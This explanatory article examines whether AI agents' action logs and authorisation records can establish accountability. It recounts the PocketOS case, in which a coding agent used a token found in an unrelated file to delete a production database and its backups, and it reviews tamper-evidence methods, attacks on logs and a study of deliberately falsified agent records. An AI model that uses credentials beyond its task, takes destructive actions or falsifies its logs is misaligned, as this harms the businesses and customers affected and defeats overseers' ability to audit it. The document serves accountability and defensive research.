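# Action logs and authorisation records as a basis for holding AI agents accountable

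## What action logs and authorisation records are

An action log is a detailed, time-ordered record of what an AI agent did. An authorisation record states who permitted an agent to do what, within which limits and for how long. An AI agent is a system that produces text and also acts through tools or accounts, for example by sending an email, paying an invoice or deleting a file. Engineers keep such records mainly for debugging and security. Computer scientists and legal scholars now ask whether the two together could also be used to determine who is accountable when an agent causes harm.

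### The PocketOS incident

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working as an agent on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent hit a credential mismatch, looked for an access token (a string of characters that a server accepts in place of a password) and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent used it to send Railway one command, volumeDelete, with the identifier of a storage volume. In nine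 seconds, this deleted the live production database and its backups, which were both stored on that volume.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, put the outage at more than 30 hours. Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*).

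Hardly anyone disputes what the agent did. Railway's own statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the same command that Crane published. The dispute is over whether anyone had permitted the action and who is responsible for the consequences. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic seemed to have made any statement.

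### What a working credential establishes

Railway's server accepted the token and carried out the deletion. Under the rule Abdelwahab describes, the server runs an operation when an authenticated caller requests it. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) calls this kind of authorisation identity-centric, because an account with sufficient permissions gets whatever action it requests. The token is therefore good evidence that Railway's system allowed its holder to delete volumes, but poor evidence that anyone at PocketOS meant to give a coding agent that power. Crane writes that the company did not know the token could delete anything and would never have stored it if it had.

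*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) defines auth(*a*) as the authority that an action *a* exercises and *A* as the authority that the user granted. The action is over-privileged when auth(*a*) is not contained in *A*. A credential sets an outer limit on auth(*a*), since the server will refuse anything beyond it, but it does not specify *A*.

An investigator looking for *A* in the PocketOS case would have to turn to the written rules, which are less clear than the headlines suggested. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, the model generated text quoting a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program for managing versions of source code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. The generated text applied the rule by analogy, describing the deletion as far worse than the commands the rule names.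 Crane adds that PocketOS had its own project rules, and *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyses AI-related losses from an insurer's side, concludes only that the permitted state "apparently" ruled out touching production. Nobody defends the deletion, but an investigator would still have to piece together the limits of the agent's permission from a vendor's prompt, a customer's rules and a token that contradicted both. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) observes that the agent broke its written rules while staying within its access.

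Permission to do a task does not cover every way of doing it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that is authorised to fix a storage overflow and does so by deleting the production database. The agent is still pursuing its assigned objective, but it did not have permission to destroy the data. An authorisation record that names only the objective would not show that the agent exceeded its authority.

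Crane and Railway also disagree about how easily PocketOS could have avoided the problem. Crane says Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, down to a single project or environment, but concedes that the easiest path led to the broadest kind. Both can be largely right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, and only the option for third-party applications has finer permissions over what it can do. His list includes no simple token only for managing domains.

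### The agent, the harness and the two records

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines a harness more strictly, requiring four elements at runtime: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; some way of managing what enters the model's context; and controls such as limits and checks. The model produces text, some of which requests tool calls, and the harness carries out those calls. Because every call passes through the harness, it usually writes the action log too. The company that makes or runs the harness may therefore hold the main evidence in a dispute about its own product.

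The principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. In the PocketOS case, the principal was PocketOS. Cursor supplied the harness, Anthropic the model and Railway the service on which the agent acted.

An action log needs enough detail for an investigator to reconstruct what an agent did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that it cover tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and the handing of tasks from one agent to another. Its example of an inadequate entry shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back. For the PocketOS deletion, a good entry would include the time, the full command, the volume's identifier, the token used and Railway's response. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* grades the evidence on the incident E2, and says it would reach E3 if the organisation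 had kept correlated records of the prompt, the agent's plan, the tool calls, the credentials, the infrastructure, the backups, the timeline and the losses.

Crane calls the model's text a confession and presents it as the agent "on the record", but the model generated it after the event, in answer to a question that already presupposed a fault. The text may be accurate, but only a record made at the time of the action could confirm that, so it is no substitute for such a record.

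An authorisation record consists of grants. A grant is a recorded permission, issued by a server or signed by a person, that others can verify. Its scope is the set of actions, objects, amounts and times it covers. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes a formal version in which a valid authorisation binds together the agent, the specific request, the context of execution and the satisfaction of an applicable policy. The Railway token falls well short of this because it opened an account to whoever held it, without reference to a particular agent, task or request. Newer delegation tokens are designed to close this gap.

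### Hashes and digital signatures

Proposals for trustworthy records rely on two cryptographic tools. The first is a hash, a short, fixed-length string that a function computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a different one, and with a good function nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash. Anyone who kept yesterday's hash of a log can recompute it today and see whether the log has changed.

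A signer computes a digital signature from a piece of data with a private key that only the signer should hold, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if the data has changed or if a different private key produced the signature.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on liability for AI agents, relies heavily on signatures. In its scheme, agents act through an entity called an A-corp, which has a human principal. When an A-corp starts a wire transfer, outsiders can check the signature to confirm that the transfer was authorised, without deciding whether "the same" agent persists from one moment to the next. Investigators can then trace the keys back to the principal. This works as long as only their authorised holders have the keys. An agent that took a signing key from a stray file, as the PocketOS agent took its token, would produce signatures that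 pass every check.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues separate three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. Auditability makes this possible and means that the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Auditors can't do this work if the system never recorded the evidence they need.

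They write the result of a sound audit as a verdict with five parts, *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*). Here *s* is the action, *c* its context, *ν* the finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy, *r* the responsible component or chain of components, and *σ* the guarantee that nobody has altered the supporting record. For PocketOS, the public accounts supply *s* and much of *c*. Most readers would enter "violate" for *ν*, though they would need to reconstruct the policy. The parties dispute *r*. Neither Crane nor Railway published anything that would let an outsider check the record for changes, so confidence in *σ* rests on two parties with opposed interests having published the same command.

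This is an auditor's notion of accountability, and people who demand accountability after an accident may want any of several things, including an explanation. The PocketOS deletion has a fairly full explanation. A powerful token was in a stray file, an old interface deleted immediately even though Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, and the backups were inside the volume they were meant to protect. Railway could act on that explanation without conceding fault, and it changed the interface so that deletions now wait 48 hours.

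Another is compensation. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* distinguishes PocketOS's own loss of data and revenue from its exposure to customers' claims, which depends on what their service contracts promised. An insurer might pay for either without finding that anybody behaved badly. Blame also requires a judgement that someone should have acted otherwise, which often depends on what that person knew, meant or neglected. Crane learned what the token could do only after the deletion, and an action log can't show whether a careful founder would have found out earlier.

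### Shared environments

An environment is shared when an agent's actions affect parties who never agreed to its instructions and cannot see them. The rental firms had no say in Cursor's system prompt or PocketOS's project rules. Railway received an authenticated request and, according to Abdelwahab, handled it exactly as it would have handled one from an automated deployment script.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a case in which a user's assistant agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, within its limit, and then deals with the letting agency's agent, which demands a complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects the overreach and stops the process, leaving the user with an incomplete application and a generic error message. The assistant stays within its permissions and the monitor works as designed, but the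 user still loses the deposit because of an agent acting for someone else.

Parties in this position need more than an operator's assurance. *Right to History* (2026) asks how people can know what happened, prove it to third parties and verify that an agent's actions stayed within authorised bounds. It finds that existing agent frameworks have rules for what agents may do but lack lasting records that an outsider could verify. In a shared environment, records must also serve as proof to third parties. A log that satisfies PocketOS is of limited use to a rental firm that must rely on PocketOS's assurance that it is accurate. An independent record, kept by a party that neither the agent nor its operator controls, would help more. Responsibility is also harder to assign when more parties are involved. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether it should lie with an agent's owner, the user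 who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent, and adds that responsibility is spread further when agents trigger one another's behaviour.

### The claim under test

The claim is that records of what an agent did and what it was permitted to do can support accountability in shared environments without proof of anyone's intent. Intent here means the purpose or state of mind behind an act, whether a person's or one ascribed to a model. An investigator would take an action from the log and compare it with the scope of the relevant grant. If the action falls outside that scope, or if no grant exists, the investigator would apply a rule, fixed beforehand, that determines which party must answer for such actions. The rule has to come from a contract, a statute or a policy, because the records do not contain it. Given the same log and token, responsibility for the PocketOS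 deletion would fall on PocketOS if the rule makes principals answer for actions outside their agents' permissions, but at least partly on Railway if it makes providers answer for credentials broader than their purpose.

Intent is left out because it is so hard to establish. Bhatia and Neuman point out that after a payment anyone can confirm whether it stayed under budget, but no later observation can confirm that it matched what the user wanted, because the user's state of mind is not observable and later feedback is influenced by the outcome. A machine's intent can also be hard to establish. Some older AI programs derived their decisions from explicitly coded beliefs, desires and intentions, so an investigator could look the intention up. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explains that modern machine-learning agents contain no such explicit item, and that an analyst who does not model their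 internal reasoning can claim at most that an agent shows evidence of intending something. Another concern is that companies may blame the system to excuse themselves. According to Brinsa, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that when AI companies had described a system as slipping out of human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. A test that relies on records would deny companies that defence without anyone having to find out what the system or its makers intended.

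## How a log is protected against later changes

Comparing an agent's actions with its permissions is useful only if the action log has integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it since the harness wrote it. Someone with full control of a computer can change any file on it, and Schneier and Kelsey (1998) pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that cryptography can't stop anyone from deleting log entries. Preventing deletion requires write-once hardware, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. But cryptography can make a log tamper-evident, so that a later check detects changes. This protects only the entries that exist. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that if an action is left out of the log, every hash and signature is still valid.

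### What an entry contains

A useful log entry, such as one for an agent's payment to a supplier, records the agent and its principal, the tool the agent called, the arguments (the details passed to the tool), the result, the time and the grant under which the agent acted.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number | 2 |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
| Agent | invoice-agent-3 |
| Principal | Northgate Joinery Ltd |
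| Tool | bank transfer |
| Arguments | £900 to Aldous Timber, invoice 4471 |
| Result | accepted, bank reference 88213 |
| Grant | G-118: pay supplier invoices of up to £500 each until 31 December 2026 |

The payment is £400 over the limit, so someone at the company might later prefer the entry to read £90.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system with fuller entries. Each entry records the call the model proposed separately from the command that ran. It also includes the verdict of any automatic policy check, the identity of any human approver, hashes of the documents the agent had retrieved and the version of the agent's code. If another agent delegated the task, the entry points to that agent's log. The field for the proposed call is labelled "intent", but it contains only a tool name and arguments. Bindschaedler and colleagues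 deliberately leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between providers and versions, it may be confidential, and contracts sometimes ban logging it.

Detailed entries also expose private data. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) therefore log a hash of the arguments instead of the arguments themselves. Anyone who receives the arguments can check them against the hash, but an investigator without them can't tell, for example, how much the agent paid. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation service that encrypts the contents and erases them after a set period. The log's hashes cover digests of the contents, so the log still passes verification after the erasure.

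### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the hash of the entry before it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. The rule is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

where *H* is a hash function and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value, such as zero.

Most of the systems described here use a hash function called SHA-256, which is impractical to calculate by hand. The principle can be shown with a toy function that multiplies the payment amount by 31 and the previous hash by 17, adds the two results and keeps the last three digits of the sum. Suppose the agent makes payments of £40, £900 and £15.

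- *h*₁ = 31 × 40 + 17 × 0 = 1,240, which gives 240
- *h*₂ = 31 × 900 + 17 × 240 = 31,980, which gives 980
- *h*₃ = 31 × 15 + 17 × 980 = 17,125, which gives 125

Now someone changes the second amount to £90 and leaves the stored hashes alone. A checker recomputes the chain from the beginning.

| Entry | Amount in the altered log | Stored hash | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40 | 240 | 240 |
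| 2 | £90 | 980 | 870 |
| 3 | £15 | 125 | 255 |

The recorded hashes of entries 2 and 3 no longer match the recalculated ones, although nobody changed entry 3. If the forger replaces entry 2's hash, 980, with 870, the mismatch at entry 3 still reveals the change. If the forger also replaces entry 3's hash, 125, with 255, every value in the log agrees again, and only someone who wrote down 125 beforehand can detect the change.

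The toy function would be useless in practice because, unlike SHA-256, it gives £1,900 the same hash as £900. Real software must also write each entry in one fixed form before hashing it, since "900" and "900.00" are the same amount but have different hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a binary format with strict rules because the common text format JSON doesn't fix the order of fields or how decimal numbers are written.

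### Merkle trees

Checking one entry against the latest hash in a chain requires every later entry. That is slow for a long log, and the later entries may concern other people. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. It combines all the records into a single hash, called the tree head, which changes if any record changes. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, the software hashes every record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only the head remains.

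Suppose a log has four entries with hashes *a*₁ to *a*₄. The next level has *b*₁ = *H*(*a*₁, *a*₂) and *b*₂ = *H*(*a*₃, *a*₄), and the head is *H*(*b*₁, *b*₂). To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the log's keeper supplies *a*₄ and *b*₁. The checker hashes entry 3 to get *a*₃, combines it with *a*₄ to get *b*₂, combines *b*₁ with *b*₂ and compares the result with the known head. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The prototype in *Right to History* produced proofs of 14 hashes for a log of 10,000 entries.

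A similar proof shows that a log has only been added to. If the four-entry tree grows to eight entries, the old head becomes the head of the new tree's left half. Someone who kept the old head needs only the head of the right half to compute the new tree's head. If the result matches the log's new head, the first four entries have not changed.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) developed a tree of this kind, the history tree, for logs whose keeper may become dishonest at an unknown time. A customer who suspects an agent's operator faces much the same problem. According to *Right to History*, their method needs about 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. Crosby and Wallach reported more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second, so speed was already a weak reason to reject the method in 2009.

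### Signatures and changing keys

A plain hash chain contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can change a record and recompute the chain. Signing the records makes this harder because a forger also needs the private key. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes software that intercepts tool calls before they run and signs each record with a key specific to the agent. However, the machine that writes the log usually has to hold the key, and anyone who steals it could sign a false version of the entire history.

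Schneier and Kelsey protected earlier log entries from intruders by replacing the key after every entry. The logging machine starts with a secret key *A*₀, which a trusted machine elsewhere also holds. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute a message authentication code, a checksum that nobody can produce without the key, over the latest hash in the chain. It then hashes the key to get the next one, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ⱼ), and destroys the old key. An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but can't work out any earlier key, because nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards. The trusted machine can recompute every key from *A*₀ and check the whole log.

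Bellare and Yee formally defined forward integrity, which protects log entries made before a break-in from later changes. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) used public-key cryptography so that checking a log no longer requires a secret that could also be used to forge entries.

These schemes assume that the logging machine destroys its old keys. That is a fair assumption if the threat is an outside intruder, but an operator who wants to be able to rewrite its own agent's history can keep a copy of *A*₀.

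Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of logs on a four-level scale:

- Level 0, none: people can change entries without detection.
- Level 1, append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them.
- Level 2, hash-chained: changing one entry invalidates the later links.
- Level 3, signed: signatures on entries or batches let a third party verify them without relying on the original system.

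A survey found tamper-evident or cryptographic protection of any kind in only two of the approaches it covered. It also warns that signing an old log can't show whether someone altered it before it was signed.

The scale is useful, but it doesn't account for who holds the signing key. Aegis logs reach level 3, yet an operator with access to the agent's key could alter them and sign them again. In a dispute with that operator, a level 2 log would be better evidence if the other party had received its latest hash every hour.

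### Checkpoints and Certificate Transparency

A checkpoint is a copy of the latest hash or tree head, usually with the number of entries, kept by somebody outside the operator's control. The largest working system built on this idea is Certificate Transparency, which protects the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. The organisations that sign these certificates, called certificate authorities, can issue a valid certificate for somebody else's website if they make a mistake or an intruder breaks into their systems.

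Certificate Transparency makes certificates visible in public logs, where a website's owner can find a wrongly issued one, though it does not prevent the certificate from being issued. The logs now cover billions of certificates. Each log is a Merkle tree whose operator signs the current head. Anyone can request a short proof that a certificate is in the tree, or that a newer tree extends an older one. Other checks require the entire dataset, and Google expects a small number of dedicated auditors to do them.

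The same design partly suits agents. Few companies would publish their agents' actions, but they can publish tree heads, which do not reveal the actions themselves. Finding people to check the logs is harder. Website owners have an obvious reason to look for false certificates, whereas a person harmed by an agent may not know that its log exists. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that operators could put up a deposit that anyone who proves fraud could claim.

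### Attacks that remain

An operator who controls both the log and the program that verifies it can change an entry and rebuild everything after it, as the forger in the worked example did. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for agents that design genetic sequences, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. A checkpoint stored outside the operator's control exposes the forgery, because the rebuilt chain ends in a different hash. BioFirewall, aiAuthZ and the prototype in *Right to History* can all export checkpoints, but leave it to someone else to store them. If an organisation installs one of these systems without arranging outside storage for the checkpoints, its own administrators can still rewrite the log undetected.

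Cutting off the newest entries is even easier, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If somebody deletes the £15 payment from the example, the hashes 240 and 980 still verify. Nguyen and Husain claim only that their log reveals edits and deletions from the middle. A checkpoint that includes the number of entries defends against this kind of cut. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves that it protects everything up to the latest checkpoint and nothing after it, so the interval between checkpoints determines how much an attacker can remove. With one event a second and a checkpoint every 100 events, the exposed period is 100 seconds. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so the entry recording it could easily fall within that period. For a log that is already complete, Schneier and Kelsey have the machine write a closing entry and destroy the last key, so that an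 intruder cannot later make the log appear to have ended earlier.

A dishonest operator may also keep two logs, each of which passes every internal check, and show one to a customer and the other to a regulator. Readers can discover the fraud by comparing the tree heads they have received, a practice known in Certificate Transparency as gossip. Another safeguard is a witness, an outside party that countersigns a head only after checking that it extends the last one it countersigned. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their heads on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers, where everyone sees the same value. They concede that a time-stamping service or a shared transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have agreed on one in advance. The blockchain is for parties who have no such agreement, which would include most strangers harmed by an agent. Those strangers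 would still need the operator to disclose the entry itself, because the ledger holds only a hash.

Replacing keys and storing checkpoints protect entries made before a key is stolen, but not those made afterwards. An intruder who controls the machine can make it log anything, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili likewise accepts that a key's custodian can sign a false record that no later check will detect. Cancelling the key limits the damage once someone notices the theft. An investigator needs an independent record, such as the bank's own list of transfers, to contradict the false entries.

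Bindschaedler and colleagues tested some of these attacks on a log of 10,000 events, trying each one at ten positions. The hash chain revealed every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed those at the final entry because no later entry existed to expose the change. Adding a Merkle tree revealed all the edits and deletions, but only blockchain checkpoints revealed a second version of the log. The Merkle tree result assumes that the forger leaves the stored tree hashes unchanged. A forger who could rebuild those hashes too would escape detection until somebody compared the log with a checkpoint.

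### What protection costs

Nian and colleagues report a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds for checking and recording a tool call. They take the figure from the Aegis paper by Yuan and colleagues, which shares two authors with theirs, so both papers rely on a single measurement. Yuan and colleagues made 1,000 consecutive tool calls on a local installation. The delay was under 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of the calls and under 23.1 for 99%. It includes extracting text from the call, a round trip to the checking server, risk classification and policy evaluation. Most of the time probably goes on vetting calls before they run, so the figure gives little indication of how much delay tamper evidence alone adds.

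*Agent Flight Recorder* gives clearer figures for the time and storage that protecting a log adds. Its main test logged 10,000 synthetic events in each of 30 runs on one Apple M-series computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Plain logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds (millionths of a second) per event, and the full system took 47.6. The paper describes this as adding about 48 microseconds, but the increase over plain logging is about 27. At the 99th percentile the time rose to 30 milliseconds, because the machine must prepare and sign a checkpoint at every hundredth event. Storage grew from 272 to 512 bytes per event. On five recordings of a real coding agent, which together contained only 38 events, the median increase was about 14 microseconds.

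Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one checkpoint per 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computation on a test network and assumed the fees, so the dollar amounts are only a guide. Publishing a checkpoint every ten events would cost ten times as much but, at one event a second, would reduce the exposed period to ten seconds.

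Saving a log entry can take far longer than the cryptography that protects it. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports about 102 microseconds to create a signature, 89 to verify one and under 15 to extend a hash chain, on an eight-core machine. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), writing a hash-chained entry took 39 to 56 microseconds in memory, but a median of 6.34 milliseconds in a real product that saved it to a database. That median comes from only 20 observations, but other prototypes also took longer than the cryptography alone would. *Proof of Execution* (2026) measured about 2.7 milliseconds per execution, of which sealing the record took 0.8. The *Right to History* prototype took 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action on a desktop computer, mostly for storage. A user would hardly notice these delays, because the model itself often takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

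Large deployments may be slower. Seyedkazemi Ardebili used 314 machines in ten regions to test the part of NovaFabric that receives completed records. It lost no records, but because each worker process handled its requests one at a time, it never handled more than 61.6 requests a second, and the 99th-percentile delay was 26.8 seconds. If a system creates checkpoints only after records arrive, a delay that long adds almost half a minute to the period in which someone could alter the records unnoticed.

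## How to tell whether a log is complete

A log that nobody has altered may still omit things the agent did or describe things that never happened. Financial auditors test for both problems. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains that financial auditing standards distinguish completeness (the books include every event) from occurrence (every event in the books took place).

Nian and colleagues also separate completeness from detail. Their action coverage rate measures how many of the relevant actions appear in a log, and their record fidelity measures whether each entry has enough fields to reconstruct the action. Missing detail is easier to notice than a missing entry, because a reader can see that a payment entry has no amount but sees nothing if the payment was never logged.

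### Two histories with the same log

Suppose Northgate Joinery, the company in the earlier sample entry, says that its agent made no payment above £500 in November, and its log shows only payments of £40 and £15. The log would look the same if the agent had also paid £900 and the company had left that payment out. Someone who checks only the log cannot tell which happened, so they cannot safely conclude that the agent was compliant or that it was non-compliant.

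*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that a sound checking rule can never confirm that no action violated the policy if the operator can omit a violation from the log without changing any independent record. A rule is sound if it confirms only true claims and rejects only false ones. For any history in which the claim is true, there is another with one added violation that the operator left out of the log. The claim is false in the second history, but the rule has the same evidence in both, so it cannot confirm the claim in either. This holds even if the log has signatures, a hash chain and outside checkpoints.

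The proof makes the following assumptions. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out actions but never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway, accurately record everything that passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

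Real operators can also invent entries. This doesn't make the log more trustworthy, since an operator with more ways to lie is no easier to check, but it does make a claim harder to disprove from the log. A bank statement showing the £900 payment would disprove Northgate's claim by itself, whereas an entry in the agent's own log would do so only if nobody had invented it. Confirming the claim would require complete statements for every account the agent could pay from.

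### The Hearsay study

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates how far this problem affects existing coding agents. It uses the legal term "hearsay" for a record that rests only on its writer's word.

One study examined 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. None had one. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the framework itself wrote the log. The other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. An AI model judged each framework by reading its source code, and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. Human annotators re-judged only that one, and agreed with the first model. The study excludes agents whose source code isn't public, such as Anthropic's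 Claude Code.

To test whether a hash chain would help, the researchers added one to the log of aider, an open-source coding agent, and then made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model never produced, saying the whole test suite had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Logs can also have gaps even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When GPT-5.5 sent several together, SWE-agent rejected them, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the model's reply nor the rejection. It did the same with calls that contained an argument it didn't accept. Over 28 runs, GPT-5.5 sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%) are missing from the saved records of 19 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 were sent in batches,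 14 had the unaccepted argument, and two remain unexplained.

SWE-agent refused nearly all of these calls, so they probably changed nothing on the computer, and an investigator who only wants to know what the agent did would miss little. But a log with this fault could also omit refused attempts to delete a database, which would be an obvious warning sign. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 were SWE-agent's.

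### What readers could tell from the log alone

The main experiment tested whether people or AI models could spot such problems by reading carefully. Five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) attempted 14 software-repair tasks twice per model. Eight tasks recreate failures from production incidents, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bugs in open-source projects. All five harnesses used Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for 140 runs each, and three also used GPT-5.5, for 84 runs.

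Each reader received the record of one run, the output of the failing test before the run, and the final changes to the code. The AI readers had to name the fault and say whether anyone had altered the record. For the second question, the researchers made one change to each of 115 records by removing an item, rewriting one or adding something that never happened. They refined the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. The results therefore apply to fairly careful alterations.

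| Reader | Named the fault | Called altered records altered | Called clean records altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

These figures are for the runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 was the agent. Five people named faults, and a separate group of 20 judged whether records had been altered. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the most alterations, but largely because it tended to label records as altered whether or not they were.

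The readers were good at diagnosing faults, but only partly because of the log. Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 64% of runs from the test output and code changes alone. The models also overrated their evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 classified 87% of the passages it cited as resting on something other than the agent's own words, but only 69% qualified under the researchers' rule. The gap was wider for Gemini 3.1 Pro (96% against 41%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (94% against 48%).

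Omissions were especially hard to detect. The researchers asked two of the models directly whether aider's records were faithful accounts. Claude Sonnet 5 answered no for 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also for 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Both did better with the invented paragraph, which Claude flagged in all 14 cases and DeepSeek in 11, probably because it described a test run for which the record contained no output. Newer models may catch more inconsistencies of that kind, but no reader can detect an omission that leaves the log identical to a faithful one.

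### Comparing the log with a second record

Dai and colleagues also kept a second record, which they call a ledger, outside the harness. One program sat between the harness and the model and saved every request and reply. Another recorded each process that started and each file that changed. The researchers then compared the ledger with the log using a short program. Items found only in the ledger are omissions from the log, and items found only in the log are inventions or rewrites. Each log format needed its own rules for dividing the log into items, and most needed exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message.

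This comparison caught every falsehood in the 28 aider runs. In a stricter test, the researchers fixed all the rules before the GPT-5.5 runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It reported omissions in 15 of those records, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped.

On 115 altered records from the DeepSeek runs, which nobody had used to develop the rules, the comparison found 109 alterations. With the exemptions chosen beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals. Further exemptions reduced that to one, but the researchers added them after seeing the records, which makes the false-alarm rate on this set harder to interpret. A later test is more reassuring because the researchers applied the rules unchanged to GPT-5.5 runs of cline and opencode. The comparison found 52 of 56 alterations there, and the check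 for inventions and rewrites flagged none of the 56 clean records.

The researchers next gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules and asked it to add fabricated text to each of 100 records without being detected. The 65 attempts that used new wording all failed, but the 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record all got past the original rules. A one-line fix made halfway through the test stopped every later attempt, but the stricter rules also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records.

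A harness can give false information to the model as well as to the log's reader. In 14 runs of mini-swe-agent, the researchers set the harness to show the model failing tests as passes. The false result appeared in both the log and the record of model traffic, so comparing the two would not reveal it. Checking the record of processes revealed the falsification in all 11 runs that had a failing result to falsify, because the test program had ended with an error code. The same check flagged nothing in 14 runs where the harness reported results accurately. For an agent that pays invoices, the bank's own list of transfers could provide a similar check.

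The study covers coding tasks of at most seven minutes in a sandbox, an isolated environment that a single operator controlled. The ledger does not record some changes. For example, the output of a run's last tool call never goes back to the model, so the ledger contains only the exit code of the process that produced that output.

Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs the sandbox is honest, which is a more serious limitation for accountability. The harness doesn't control their ledger, but the operator does, so the ledger would be weak evidence in a dispute with an operator who also controlled the harness. They therefore also retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly.

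### Where an independent record can come from

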